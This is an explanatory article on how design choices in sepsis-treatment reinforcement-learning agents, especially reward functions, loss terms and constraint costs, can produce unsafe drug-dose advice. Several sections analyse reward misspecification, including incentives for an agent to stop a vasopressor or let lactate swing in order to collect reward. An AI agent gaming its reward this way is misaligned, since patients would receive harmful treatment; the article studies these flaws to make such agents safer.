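# How design choices, including the cost function, lead a clinical reinforcement-learning agent to unsafe recommendations

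## What is decided before a reinforcement-learning agent is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Researchers have trained agents on hospital records to advise doctors on treatment, mainly in intensive care. They usually study sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Before training, the designers choose what the agent can recommend, what patient information it receives, what earns reward and what its training penalises, and some of these choices lead to dangerous advice.

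An agent might advise moving a patient with sepsis from no vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, to the highest dose level the agent can choose in a single four-hour step. The median dose at that level is 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, classed this jump as hazardous and found that an agent they had trained made such jumps far more often than the clinicians in the records had. Doctors usually call a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, high once it passes 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and they change it gradually. The drug's half-life in the body is seconds or minutes, so a sudden change in dose acts fast. A sharp rise can cause very high blood pressure, a disturbed heart rhythm or a stroke, and a sharp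 drop can cause blood pressure to collapse and the kidneys to fail.

A design-time cause of unsafe advice is a choice that designers make while they specify and train the agent. It can produce unsafe advice even when every input is right, and it will do so again for the next patient with the same readings. A fault in use instead gives the agent wrong data, as when somebody enters a lactate result in the wrong unit or the laboratory returns another patient's results. That fault is gone once somebody corrects the entry. Jia and colleagues list five design-time causes (the patient features, the reward function, the "cost function", the training settings and the training data) and, separately, five ways for wrong data to reach a finished agent. A doctor still has to accept the advice and a nurse has to set the pump, so there are later chances to catch an error, but this section covers the design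 choices that lead the agent to make it.

### Sepsis and the 25 treatments

Doctors treat severe sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids to refill the circulation, and vasopressors when fluids do not restore blood pressure. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours for patients whose tissues get too little blood, and a vasopressor if their blood pressure stays low. It recommends norepinephrine first, with an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mm Hg.

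After those first hours the guidance is looser. The panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, and a 2026 review, *Sepsis*, reports that two large trials found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive and comparator strategies. Too much norepinephrine causes arrhythmias and ischaemic complications, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, but the best starting dose and time remain unclear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) gave this uncertainty as a reason for training an agent to use these two treatments. It also means that nobody can check the agent's dose against a known correct dose.

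Raghu and colleagues took their patients from MIMIC-III, an open database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues built from the records of one Boston hospital and described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). It covers 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital and holds 94,458 stays, according to *M3*. An agent trained on either database therefore learns from the practices of a single hospital.

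To turn the records into decisions, Raghu and colleagues cut each patient's stay into four-hour windows and noted the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each. They then sorted each drug into five levels: none, and four levels that each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses. Five levels of fluid times five of vasopressor make 25 combinations, and the agent recommends one of them per window. Jia and colleagues give these vasopressor levels for their version:

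| Vasopressor level | Range (mcg/kg/min) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 |

The grid of dose levels already influences the agent's advice. The levels are based on how often doctors gave each dose, so the top level covers a very wide range of doses, and the median dose nearly triples from level 3 to level 4. The agent's network also has a separate output for each combination of levels and no built-in measure of distance between combinations, so a change from level 0 to level 4 counts as no larger than a change from level 0 to level 1.

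An agent's recommendations also depend on which treatments its designers let it choose from. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained an agent whose only decision was when to intubate (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The agent had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared.

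### One patient, one four-hour step

The *state* is the information the agent has at the start of a window. In Raghu and colleagues' agent, it is a list of 48 numbers, including age, blood pressure, lactate and the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, in which higher is worse). The *action* is one of the 25 combinations. At the end of the window the patient is in a new state, and the *reward function* assigns a number to what happened. Gottesman and colleagues used a simple reward function that gives zero at every step until the last, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

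The method assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything that matters from the patient's history. How designers compress that history can greatly change the agent's advice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and trained an agent. They then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new agents agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the agreement fell to 14%.

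A *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards to come. With γ = 0.95 and an average stay of 13 windows, survival is worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51, at the start of the stay. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a treatment protocol that can use more detail about the individual patient. Doctors also have a policy, even if it is unwritten. In Gottesman and colleagues' cohort, 21% of patients died, so the doctors' policy was worth roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

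The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from giving treatment a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A trained agent of this kind recommends whichever of the 25 treatments has the highest estimated Q. It therefore recommends the jump from nothing to 0.786 when that treatment has the highest estimate, and explaining the recommendation means finding out why the estimate was highest.

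Nobody knows the true action values at the outset. Q-learning, the method behind most of the early sepsis agents, builds the estimates out of one another. For each recorded step it forms a target:

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$$

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ the next state, a′ any treatment available there, and θ the weights of the neural network that computes Q. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next treatment, as the network currently estimates it. If the reward is 0 and the best treatment in the next window has an estimated value of 40, the target is 0.95 × 40 = 38.

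The maximum in that formula introduces an upward bias, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be one that errs upward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if all m actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum overshoots by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For 25 actions that is 0.92, nearly the largest error possible. Each inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier steps.

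Their remedy, the double deep Q-network, keeps two copies of the network. The main network has weights θ. The target network has weights θ′, which the program copies from the main network every so often and otherwise holds still. The target and the loss become:

$$Q_{\text{double-target}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta);\ \theta'\big)$$

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q_{\text{double-target}} - Q(s, a; \theta)\big)^2\big]$$

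The main network selects the next treatment, and the target network estimates that treatment's value. (The explanatory text in Jia and colleagues' paper reverses these roles, but their equation matches this description.) The loss is the average squared gap between the target and the main network's current estimate. In the example, if the target network estimates the selected treatment's value at 32 instead of 40, the target drops to 30.4. If the main network's current estimate for the treatment the patient received is 35, the gap is 4.6, and training adjusts θ to shrink such gaps across the dataset. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this is only a partial remedy, because the second network is an older copy of the first and shares many of its errors.

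### Three things called the "cost function"

Jia and colleagues list an inappropriate "cost function" among the design-time causes, by which they mean the loss L(θ). Elsewhere, "cost function" or just "cost" refers to two other things, and changing one of these three has a quite different effect from changing another.

A cost can be a negative reward. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes death in the early sepsis studies as a "penalty (negative reward)". Such a cost enters through r in the target. A penalty at the last window of the stay lowers the value of the window before, and so on back to the first. The agent weighs the penalty against everything else that r counts, so a large enough gain elsewhere can offset it.

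The training loss is used later, when the program fits the network. In its plain form, it measures whether the estimates are consistent with the rewards and with one another. It has no clinical content, so a network can have a very low loss and still recommend the jump. Designers can add terms to the loss. Raghu and colleagues penalised Q-values beyond ±20 to keep the estimates in a sensible range, and Jia and colleagues later penalised sudden dose changes. Such terms leave r unchanged but push the estimates away from what the rewards alone would imply.

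A constraint cost is a separate tally of harm. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard form, the constrained Markov decision process, in which a task reward and a constraint cost are two distinct functions. The agent maximises its expected return J_r while its expected total cost J_c stays at or below a limit d. For the dose problem, designers might count 1 for every window in which the vasopressor moves by more than 0.75, and let d be the number of such windows they will tolerate. The usual way to solve the problem is to attach a multiplier λ to the excess:

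$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\, \big]$$

The program improves the policy π for the current λ, then adjusts λ, and repeats. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while the policy stays within it. At any fixed λ, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. A constraint cost thus acts as a negative reward whose weight is set by the algorithm. The designers no longer have to guess that weight, but they do have to specify what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, regard this as inherently difficult in medicine, partly because patients differ in what they tolerate.

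A limit on expected cost applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still severely harm a few patients. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore doubts that such limits are enough where a rare violation is severe. Zhao has a similar concern about writing absolute clinical exclusions as large negative rewards, because the agent can still violate an exclusion if it gains enough reward elsewhere. A hard limit avoids both problems by removing an action from the agent's choices regardless of its expected reward, but someone has to know in advance which actions to remove.

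### When the reward misses the goal

The goal of sepsis treatment is survival, but survival is known only at the end and gives little guidance about any single dose. Designers therefore often add a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a falling SOFA score. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward function scores and what its designers or patients want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey about language models, gives a stricter definition that applies equally well here: a proxy is misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. A proxy that scores the worse of two treatment courses higher is therefore misspecified, while doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the order unchanged.

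*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a reward can be misspecified. In misweighting, the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. In a sepsis reward, for example, a drop in lactate might outweigh a real loss in the chance of survival. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as an organ-failure score to represent recovery. In an error of scope, the reward measures the right thing over too narrow a range, such as survival until the patient leaves intensive care when the patient also cares about the months afterward.

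The sudden dose change fits this picture fairly well. If a reward function depends only on SOFA, lactate and survival, two treatments that leave the patient with the same readings after four hours earn the same reward, even if one made the blood pressure swing in between. Yan and colleagues note that a SOFA-based reward favours movement towards normal physiology but does not guarantee that the patient is safe at each step. Giving the agent more kinds of action can make matters worse. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that also decides which tests to order. It might stop suggesting blood tests, because a test that reveals a worsening infection lowers its reward.

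An agent can make a dangerous recommendation even when its reward function is sound. It may have overestimated a Q-value, the state may leave out something important, or the records may include very few patients who received that treatment.

### Learning and judging from old records

Clinical agents usually learn *offline*, from records of past treatment, because they cannot experiment on patients as they could in a video game. Each record contains a state, the action the doctor took, the reward and the next state, but not what would have happened after a different action. According to Riachi and colleagues, the network therefore has to extrapolate for combinations of state and treatment that do not occur in the data, and it tends to overestimate their value.

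Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. There were no records of very sick patients left untreated to show that this was worse. The example also involves *confounding*, because severity of illness affects both the dose and the risk of death. An agent with incomplete information about severity will wrongly attribute deaths to the dose.

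The ban on experiments extends to testing. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have done, using records of patients whom doctors treated under their own policy. In its basic form it is a weighted average over N patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

R_n is the total reward in patient n's record. The weight w_n is the product of one ratio per window: the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received (π_e), divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it (π_b). Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's advice therefore count for more. But if the new policy always recommends a single treatment per state, one window in which the doctors gave a different treatment makes w_n zero, and that patient's record contributes nothing.

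With 25 options per window, few patients were treated exactly as the agent would have treated them, so nearly all drop out of the estimate. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of 25 had a weight above zero, and they had stayed for 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients remained. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest on one of their estimators, because the only patients left in the calculation had not needed either. More elaborate estimators fill the gaps with a model's predictions, so the model's errors affect their results. Raghu and colleagues' estimate favoured the agent over the clinicians, but they acknowledged that it often relied on predicted reward alone and that they could not easily offer statistical guarantees.

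Off-policy evaluation helps rule out policies that the data cannot support and identify treatment patterns worth studying further. Zhao makes it the third of six steps, before stress tests, prospective studies and monitoring after deployment, because a good score on historical data is not evidence of better care.

*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) names inappropriate reward definitions, alongside confounding and small effective samples, as a problem for these estimates. Data from more patients would not fix a bad reward definition, because the R in the formula is normally the sum of the same rewards that the agent learned to maximise. If the reward function has no term for sudden changes of dose, a policy full of them is not penalised in the evaluation unless the harm affects an outcome that the function does count. A high estimate is then evidence that the agent does well by its designers'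 reward function, but not that the function is right. Evaluators can replace R with another recorded outcome, such as survival at 90 days, but they will only think to do so if they already suspect the original reward.

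## The first objectives for sepsis treatment, 2017–2018

Between 2017 and the start of 2019, Matthieu Komorowski, a doctor at Imperial College London, co-wrote three papers that each presented a different design for a sepsis agent. All three agents learned from the same Boston database and chose from a five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, but their rewards dealt differently with the fact that survival is known only at the end. One agent received a reward for every four-hour window in which organ failure or lactate improved, another only if the patient survived, and the third when a computer model's estimate of the patient's risk of death fell.

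### A reward for falling SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues wanted their agent to gain when the patient improved and lose when the patient got worse. They measured this with two indicators. The SOFA score adds up the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Lactate in the blood rises when tissues get too little oxygen, as happens when sepsis lowers the blood pressure. For every window except the last, the reward is:

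$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA}' = \text{SOFA} > 0) + C_1(\text{SOFA}' - \text{SOFA}) + C_2\tanh(\text{Lactate}' - \text{Lactate})$$

A prime (′) marks a value at the next window. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The coefficients are C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. At the last window, the agent receives +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not.

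Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 while lactate rises from 2 to 3 millimoles per litre. The SOFA term is −0.125 × (−1) = +0.125, and the lactate term is −2 × tanh(1), or about −1.52. The C₀ term is zero because the score changed. The total reward for the window is about −1.40, a value that indicates clear deterioration even though organ failure has eased.

The two indicators have very unequal weights. A lactate rise of 1 lowers the reward as much as a SOFA rise of 12 points, half the scale. The final rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so each percentage point of survival is worth 0.30 before discounting. The same lactate rise therefore lowers the reward as much as a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of death. Raghu and colleagues give no clinical argument for these ratios. They tried several sets of coefficients and chose this one to keep the intermediate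 rewards small enough not to eclipse the final ±15. They used tanh for the same reason, because the largest lactate changes in the data were far bigger than the average change and tanh caps the term at 2 points either way.

That cap applies to each window, not the whole stay. The records run from 24 hours before sepsis was diagnosed to 48 hours after, which allows up to 18 windows. If lactate falls from 15 to 3 in twelve steps of 1, the lactate term adds about 18.3 in total, more than the reward for survival. Such a patient is unusual, and on average the final reward seems to have outweighed the other terms, as intended. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh, 2018) used the same reward for an agent that first learns to simulate patients, and found that the doctors' treatment had an average return of 9.90. In that cohort 15,583 of 17,898 patients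 survived, so the final reward alone would average about 11.1 before discounting.

The C₀ term also doesn't distinguish high SOFA scores from low ones, although the paper describes the reward function as penalising high scores. The term subtracts 0.025 whenever the score is above zero and unchanged, so a patient whose score stays at 20 loses as much as one whose score stays at 1.

The resulting agent mostly withheld vasopressors from patients with low and medium SOFA scores, as the doctors had. For medium scores (5 to 15), mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the agent would have chosen. Above 15, the agent's choices differed from the doctors', and patients who had received the doses it would have chosen no longer had the lowest mortality. Raghu and colleagues thought this was probably because the records included few such patients, and they advised against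 relying on the agent for scores in this range.

### The AI Clinician's reward for survival

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) gave their agent a reward only at the end of each patient's record, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The agent sorted patients into 750 states by their measurements and learned the value of each treatment in each state.

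In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski (2019) explained at more length why he rewarded the agent only for 90-day survival, the outcome that matters to patients. He had considered rewarding short-term goals such as normal blood pressure, good urine output or falling lactate, but objected that nobody knows the right target for an individual patient. Trials that compared blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and the best target probably varies between patients and over time. He also cited trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but led to worse long-term survival. His argument is also an objection to the lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' design, which he had helped to write.

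He set the discount factor at 0.99 because he considered a late death as bad as an early one. Over 18 windows, 0.99 leaves 83% of the final reward's value, whereas 0.9 would leave 15%, so later deaths would have counted much less in the agent's training.

A single reward at the end avoids having to choose a proxy, but it makes it harder to tell which treatment deserves the credit. The AI Clinician's records stop about 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, while the outcome can occur up to three months later. Komorowski describes patients who were severely ill when their records stopped but survived. The last recorded treatment directly receives the +100, although it may have had little to do with the recovery. Similarly, if a patient looks well at 48 hours and dies in the second month, the last recorded treatment is penalized.

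Rare events in the data can cause similar problems. Of the 18,800 possible combinations of state and treatment, 72.5% never occurred in the training records. Others occurred once or twice, and some of those were followed by a sudden recovery that was probably a data error or a fluke. Because the agent is trained to maximize survival, it would recommend a treatment based on one such case. Komorowski therefore removed the rarest combinations, so that the agent could recommend only treatments that doctors had given a fair number of times in that state. This hard limit protects against treatments with little evidence behind them, but it does not exclude a common treatment that is dangerous for a particular patient, such as a high vasopressor dose for someone who was on none four hours earlier.

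Komorowski and colleagues reported that the agent's treatments had, on average, a reliably higher value than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the agent's choices, and concluded that the agent's advice could improve outcomes. They had trained the agent on 17,083 admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from 128 other American hospitals. The test database did not record deaths at 90 days, so they used survival to hospital discharge instead. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the agent's at 84.5. Without discounting, those values would correspond to about 78 and 92 survivors in every 100 patients. About 84 in every 100 patients in that database actually survived, so discounting explains some of the gap between that figure and the doctors' 78, but the agent's estimated gain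 was still very large.

The agent reached this value by recommending less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had used. Doctors gave vasopressors to patients in the test database 17% of the time, and the agent would have given them 30% of the time. The study called for prospective trials before any clinical use, and other researchers soon questioned whether the historical data could support its estimates.

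### A reward for lower predicted risk

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep mortality as the goal while still giving the agent feedback in every window. They first trained a neural network to estimate the probability of death, f(o), from the patient's current measurements o. The agent's reward was the fall in the log-odds of death from one window to the next:

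$$r = \log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)} - \log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. If the predicted risk drops from 20% to 10%, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.11 and the reward is +0.81. A drop from 60% to 50% gives only +0.41. Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied little, and the resulting rewards fell between −3 and +3. They added no extra reward for survival at the end.

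They gave two reasons for leaving out actual survival. It was hard to tell which of many treatments had caused a death, and with mortality as the objective, they could not reliably estimate from the records how well a policy would do. They also based the risk estimate on current measurements alone, without the patient's history, so that doctors could understand the reward more easily.

The agent's success therefore depends on the risk model, which classified only 73.1% of test cases correctly. A patient whose predicted risk falls steadily still counts as a success in the agent's total even if the patient then dies. Peng and colleagues estimated a value of 3.76 for the doctors' policy and 5.72 for their best agent, but this difference is in predicted log-odds rather than lives saved.

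Peng and colleagues' best agent blended two policies. One copied the treatments given to similar patients who had survived, and the other came from a deep Q-network like that of Raghu and colleagues. On its own, the Q-network recommended the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressor 3.8 times as often as doctors had given it. Peng and colleagues observed this behaviour but did not trace it to the reward. They warned instead that neural networks can assign unreliable values to treatments.

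### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning, long predates sepsis agents. Its known danger is that an agent may learn to collect the added rewards instead of reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) derived a condition under which added rewards avoid this danger, and traced some well-known failures to rewards that did not meet it.

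The designer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a patient, this could be a measure of health. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ must then take the form that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives as:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole stay, these rewards nearly all cancel. The potential of each state along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the patient arrives there, and once with a minus sign, when the patient leaves. After T steps only the two ends remain:

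$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the patient is already in that state when treatment starts. The other term approaches zero as the process continues, provided the potential is bounded. In a process that ends, the term is zero if the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out. The values of all 25 treatments in a given state also shift equally, so the best treatment stays the same.

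*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that an added reward without this form may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about how the process behaves. Such a reward is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but it will not necessarily mislead an agent.

Raghu and colleagues' lactate term does not meet the condition for a potential-based reward. Suppose a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 4, then falls to 3 and back to 2, and every other reading ends where it started. The term gives −2 × tanh(2), or −1.93, for the rise and 2 × tanh(1), or +1.52, for each fall. Without discounting, the total is +1.12. A patient whose lactate stays at 2 for the same three windows gets zero from this term. A potential-based reward would give both patients the same total, because they start and finish in the same state.

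With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first patient still gains 1.07, and the gain is positive for any γ above about 0.73. The comparison with a stable patient is needed because a loop can earn something even under a proper potential-based reward when γ is below 1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people sometimes overstate the guarantee, which is only that going round a loop cannot earn more than any other course.

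The problem comes from applying tanh to the change in lactate. Because tanh flattens out, one large change counts for less than several small changes that add up to the same amount. A jump from 2 to 6 lowers the reward by 2.00, and four falls of 1 back to 2 raise it by 6.09, for a net gain of 4.09. Under the formula, this gain is equivalent to raising survival by nearly 14 percentage points. The cap that was meant to protect the final reward therefore rewards sudden deterioration followed by slow recovery. It also gives a smaller reward for clearing lactate quickly than for clearing it gradually. Designers could have kept the cap without this effect by applying tanh to a scaled lactate level and rewarding changes in the result.

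Raghu and colleagues do not report that their agent raised a patient's lactate in order to lower it again. The example only identifies an incentive in the formula. To act on it, the agent would need a treatment that has this effect on patients and enough records to learn it from.

The SOFA terms come closer to meeting the condition. The C₁ term is a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to −0.125 times the score, except that it lacks the factor γ. Without discounting, rises and falls cancel when the score returns to its starting value. But the reward does not set the last potential to zero when the record ends, so the agent keeps a bonus of at most 3 points for finishing with a lower score. The designers presumably wanted this bonus. The C₀ term breaks the condition slightly. The agent loses 0.05 when a patient's score stays at 8 for two windows, but nothing when the score goes from 8 to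 9 and back.

Peng and colleagues' reward is also a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to minus the log-odds of death, so an agent gains almost nothing by letting predicted risk rise and fall. But the theorem guarantees only that adding such a difference to an underlying reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and here there is no underlying reward. If they had included γ and set the final potential to zero, every policy would have earned the same total and the agent would have had nothing to learn. The agent instead learns mainly from the predicted risk when the record ends, with a small contribution from the risk at each earlier window, and the guarantee does not correct for errors in the risk model.

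### How stopping a vasopressor can raise the reward

Raghu and colleagues' reward has another weakness, which comes from how doctors calculate the SOFA score. The cardiovascular part, worth 0 to 4 points, depends on the drugs a patient receives as well as on blood pressure. In the original score, a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg and no vasopressor gets 1 point. A patient on norepinephrine gets 3 points for up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 points above that. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that an hour of norepinephrine at a dose well below 0.1 is enough for the 3 points.

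This makes sense for a score that describes how ill someone is. A patient who needs norepinephrine to keep a normal blood pressure has a failing circulation, which a score based on pressure alone would miss. The dose is also related to the risk of death. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*, studied 11,892 sepsis patients who received such drugs during their first day in intensive care. Mortality rose from 11% among those whose peak dose was at most 0.1 to 47% among those above 0.5. They caution that these figures do not measure the effect of the treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses, and stopping the drug does not make them less sick.

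However, an agent's reward depends on the score regardless of why the score changed. Suppose a patient is receiving norepinephrine at 0.04, the median of the lowest dose level in Jia and colleagues' grid. The cardiovascular score is 3. If the agent stops the drug and the patient's blood pressure then stays below 70, the score falls to 1. If nothing else has changed, Raghu and colleagues' formula gives the agent +0.25, as if the patient had improved. If the agent had continued the drug and the total score had stayed the same, it would have received −0.025.

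In October 2025, an international group published the first revision of the score in almost 30 years. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, used data from more than 3.3 million intensive-care patients to set and test the new thresholds. Norepinephrine and epinephrine together now score 2 points for a dose of up to 0.2, 3 points up to 0.4 and 4 points above that. Low pressure without a drug still scores 1 point, which the medical newsletter *SOFA-2 Update* lists as unchanged. Applied to the median doses in Jia and colleagues' grid, the two versions give:

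| Norepinephrine dose (mcg/kg/min) | Points, original SOFA | Points, SOFA-2 | Reward for stopping, original | Reward for stopping, SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 0.135 | 4 | 2 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| 0.27 | 4 | 3 | +0.375 | +0.25 |
| 0.786 | 4 | 4 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

The reward calculations assume that the pressure is below 70 after the drug stops and that the other organs' scores stay the same. The revised score, SOFA-2, reduces the incentive at low and middle doses but leaves it unchanged at the highest. The original score gives 4 points to both a dose of 0.135 and a dose of 0.786, so for a patient who was on no vasopressor, the agent receives the same penalty for a moderate start as for a jump to the top level. SOFA-2 improves on this by penalizing the jump by 0.25 more than the moderate start.

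In both versions, the cardiovascular score of a patient on no drug does not depend on how low the pressure falls. Pressures of 68 and 40 both score 1. SOFA-2 has a finer scale, which gives 2 points for a pressure of 50 to 59, 3 for 40 to 49 and 4 for below 40, but Ranzani and colleagues reserve it for patients who cannot have these drugs, either because the hospital has none or because doctors have decided to limit treatment. If the designers of an agent used that scale for everyone without a drug, stopping norepinephrine would no longer improve the score of a patient whose pressure then collapsed. The kidney part of SOFA-2 already works this way. A patient who meets the criteria for dialysis scores 4 whether or not doctors start it, so withholding dialysis does not improve the score.

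Standard scoring also delays the effect. SOFA-2 uses the worst value for each organ over 24 hours, so the score may not fall until a day after the last dose. Discounting makes a delayed reward slightly smaller but does not cancel it. Raghu and colleagues do not state what period they used to calculate the score for each four-hour window.

Other parts of the reward discourage stopping the vasopressor too early. Under the original scoring, stopping gains the agent at most 0.40 more than continuing at an unchanged SOFA score, which equals the reward for a 1.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. A lactate rise of about 0.2 would cancel that gain, so the agent loses more than it gained if the patient clearly deteriorates. The incentive to stop matters most when the harm is small, comes later, or does not appear in the measurements. The scoring also discourages starting a vasopressor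 for a patient with low blood pressure, because doing so raises the SOFA score and lowers the agent's reward by up to 0.375 in that window.

No published result shows that this incentive made Raghu and colleagues' agent stop vasopressors. The agent used them sparingly, but so did the doctors whose records it learned from, and many patients with sepsis do not have low blood pressure. The AI Clinician's reward does not use SOFA, so stopping a drug does not directly increase the reward. Its training records posed a related problem, because doctors who judge further treatment futile often stop high doses of vasopressors shortly before the patient dies. The designers excluded patients with this pattern because their doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

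Peng and colleagues' reward might have the same weakness, though less visibly. The 50 measurements they list for each patient include the SOFA score and the current vasopressor dose. They trained the risk model on 45 of them but don't name the five they left out. If the model used the dose or the SOFA score, it would probably have learned that patients on high doses die more often, and its estimate of the risk of death could fall when the agent stopped the drug.

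### What the three objectives leave out

None of the three reward functions accounts for the condition of surviving patients. The AI Clinician receives +100 whether a patient has gone home or still needs dialysis at 90 days. Raghu and colleagues' agent receives its +15 when a patient survives intensive care, although elsewhere in the paper they name death in hospital as the outcome of interest. These outcomes differ for patients who leave intensive care but die on an ordinary ward. Peng and colleagues' reward does not include the patient's actual outcome.

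These objectives count the burden of treatment only where it happens to affect another term in the formula. Raghu and colleagues' agent is penalized for vasopressors only through the SOFA score, and it is not penalized for any amount of fluid. For the AI Clinician, two treatments with the same chance of survival have the same value, even if one involves far more drug. The agent will choose whichever has the higher estimated value, and the estimates may differ only by chance.

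None of the formulas includes the dose or the change from one dose to the next. Raghu and colleagues' agent could not reliably detect a sudden change in dose, because the 48 numbers that describe each patient do not include the current vasopressor dose. The SOFA score partly reflects the dose, but its original version scores every norepinephrine dose above 0.1 the same. Raghu and colleagues also averaged repeated measurements within each four-hour window, which hides some of the effects of a sudden change. A patient who spends two hours with a pressure of 50 and two hours at 90 can appear in the data with the same pressure as a patient who was steady at 70.

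## The first checks on what the agents recommended, 2019–2020

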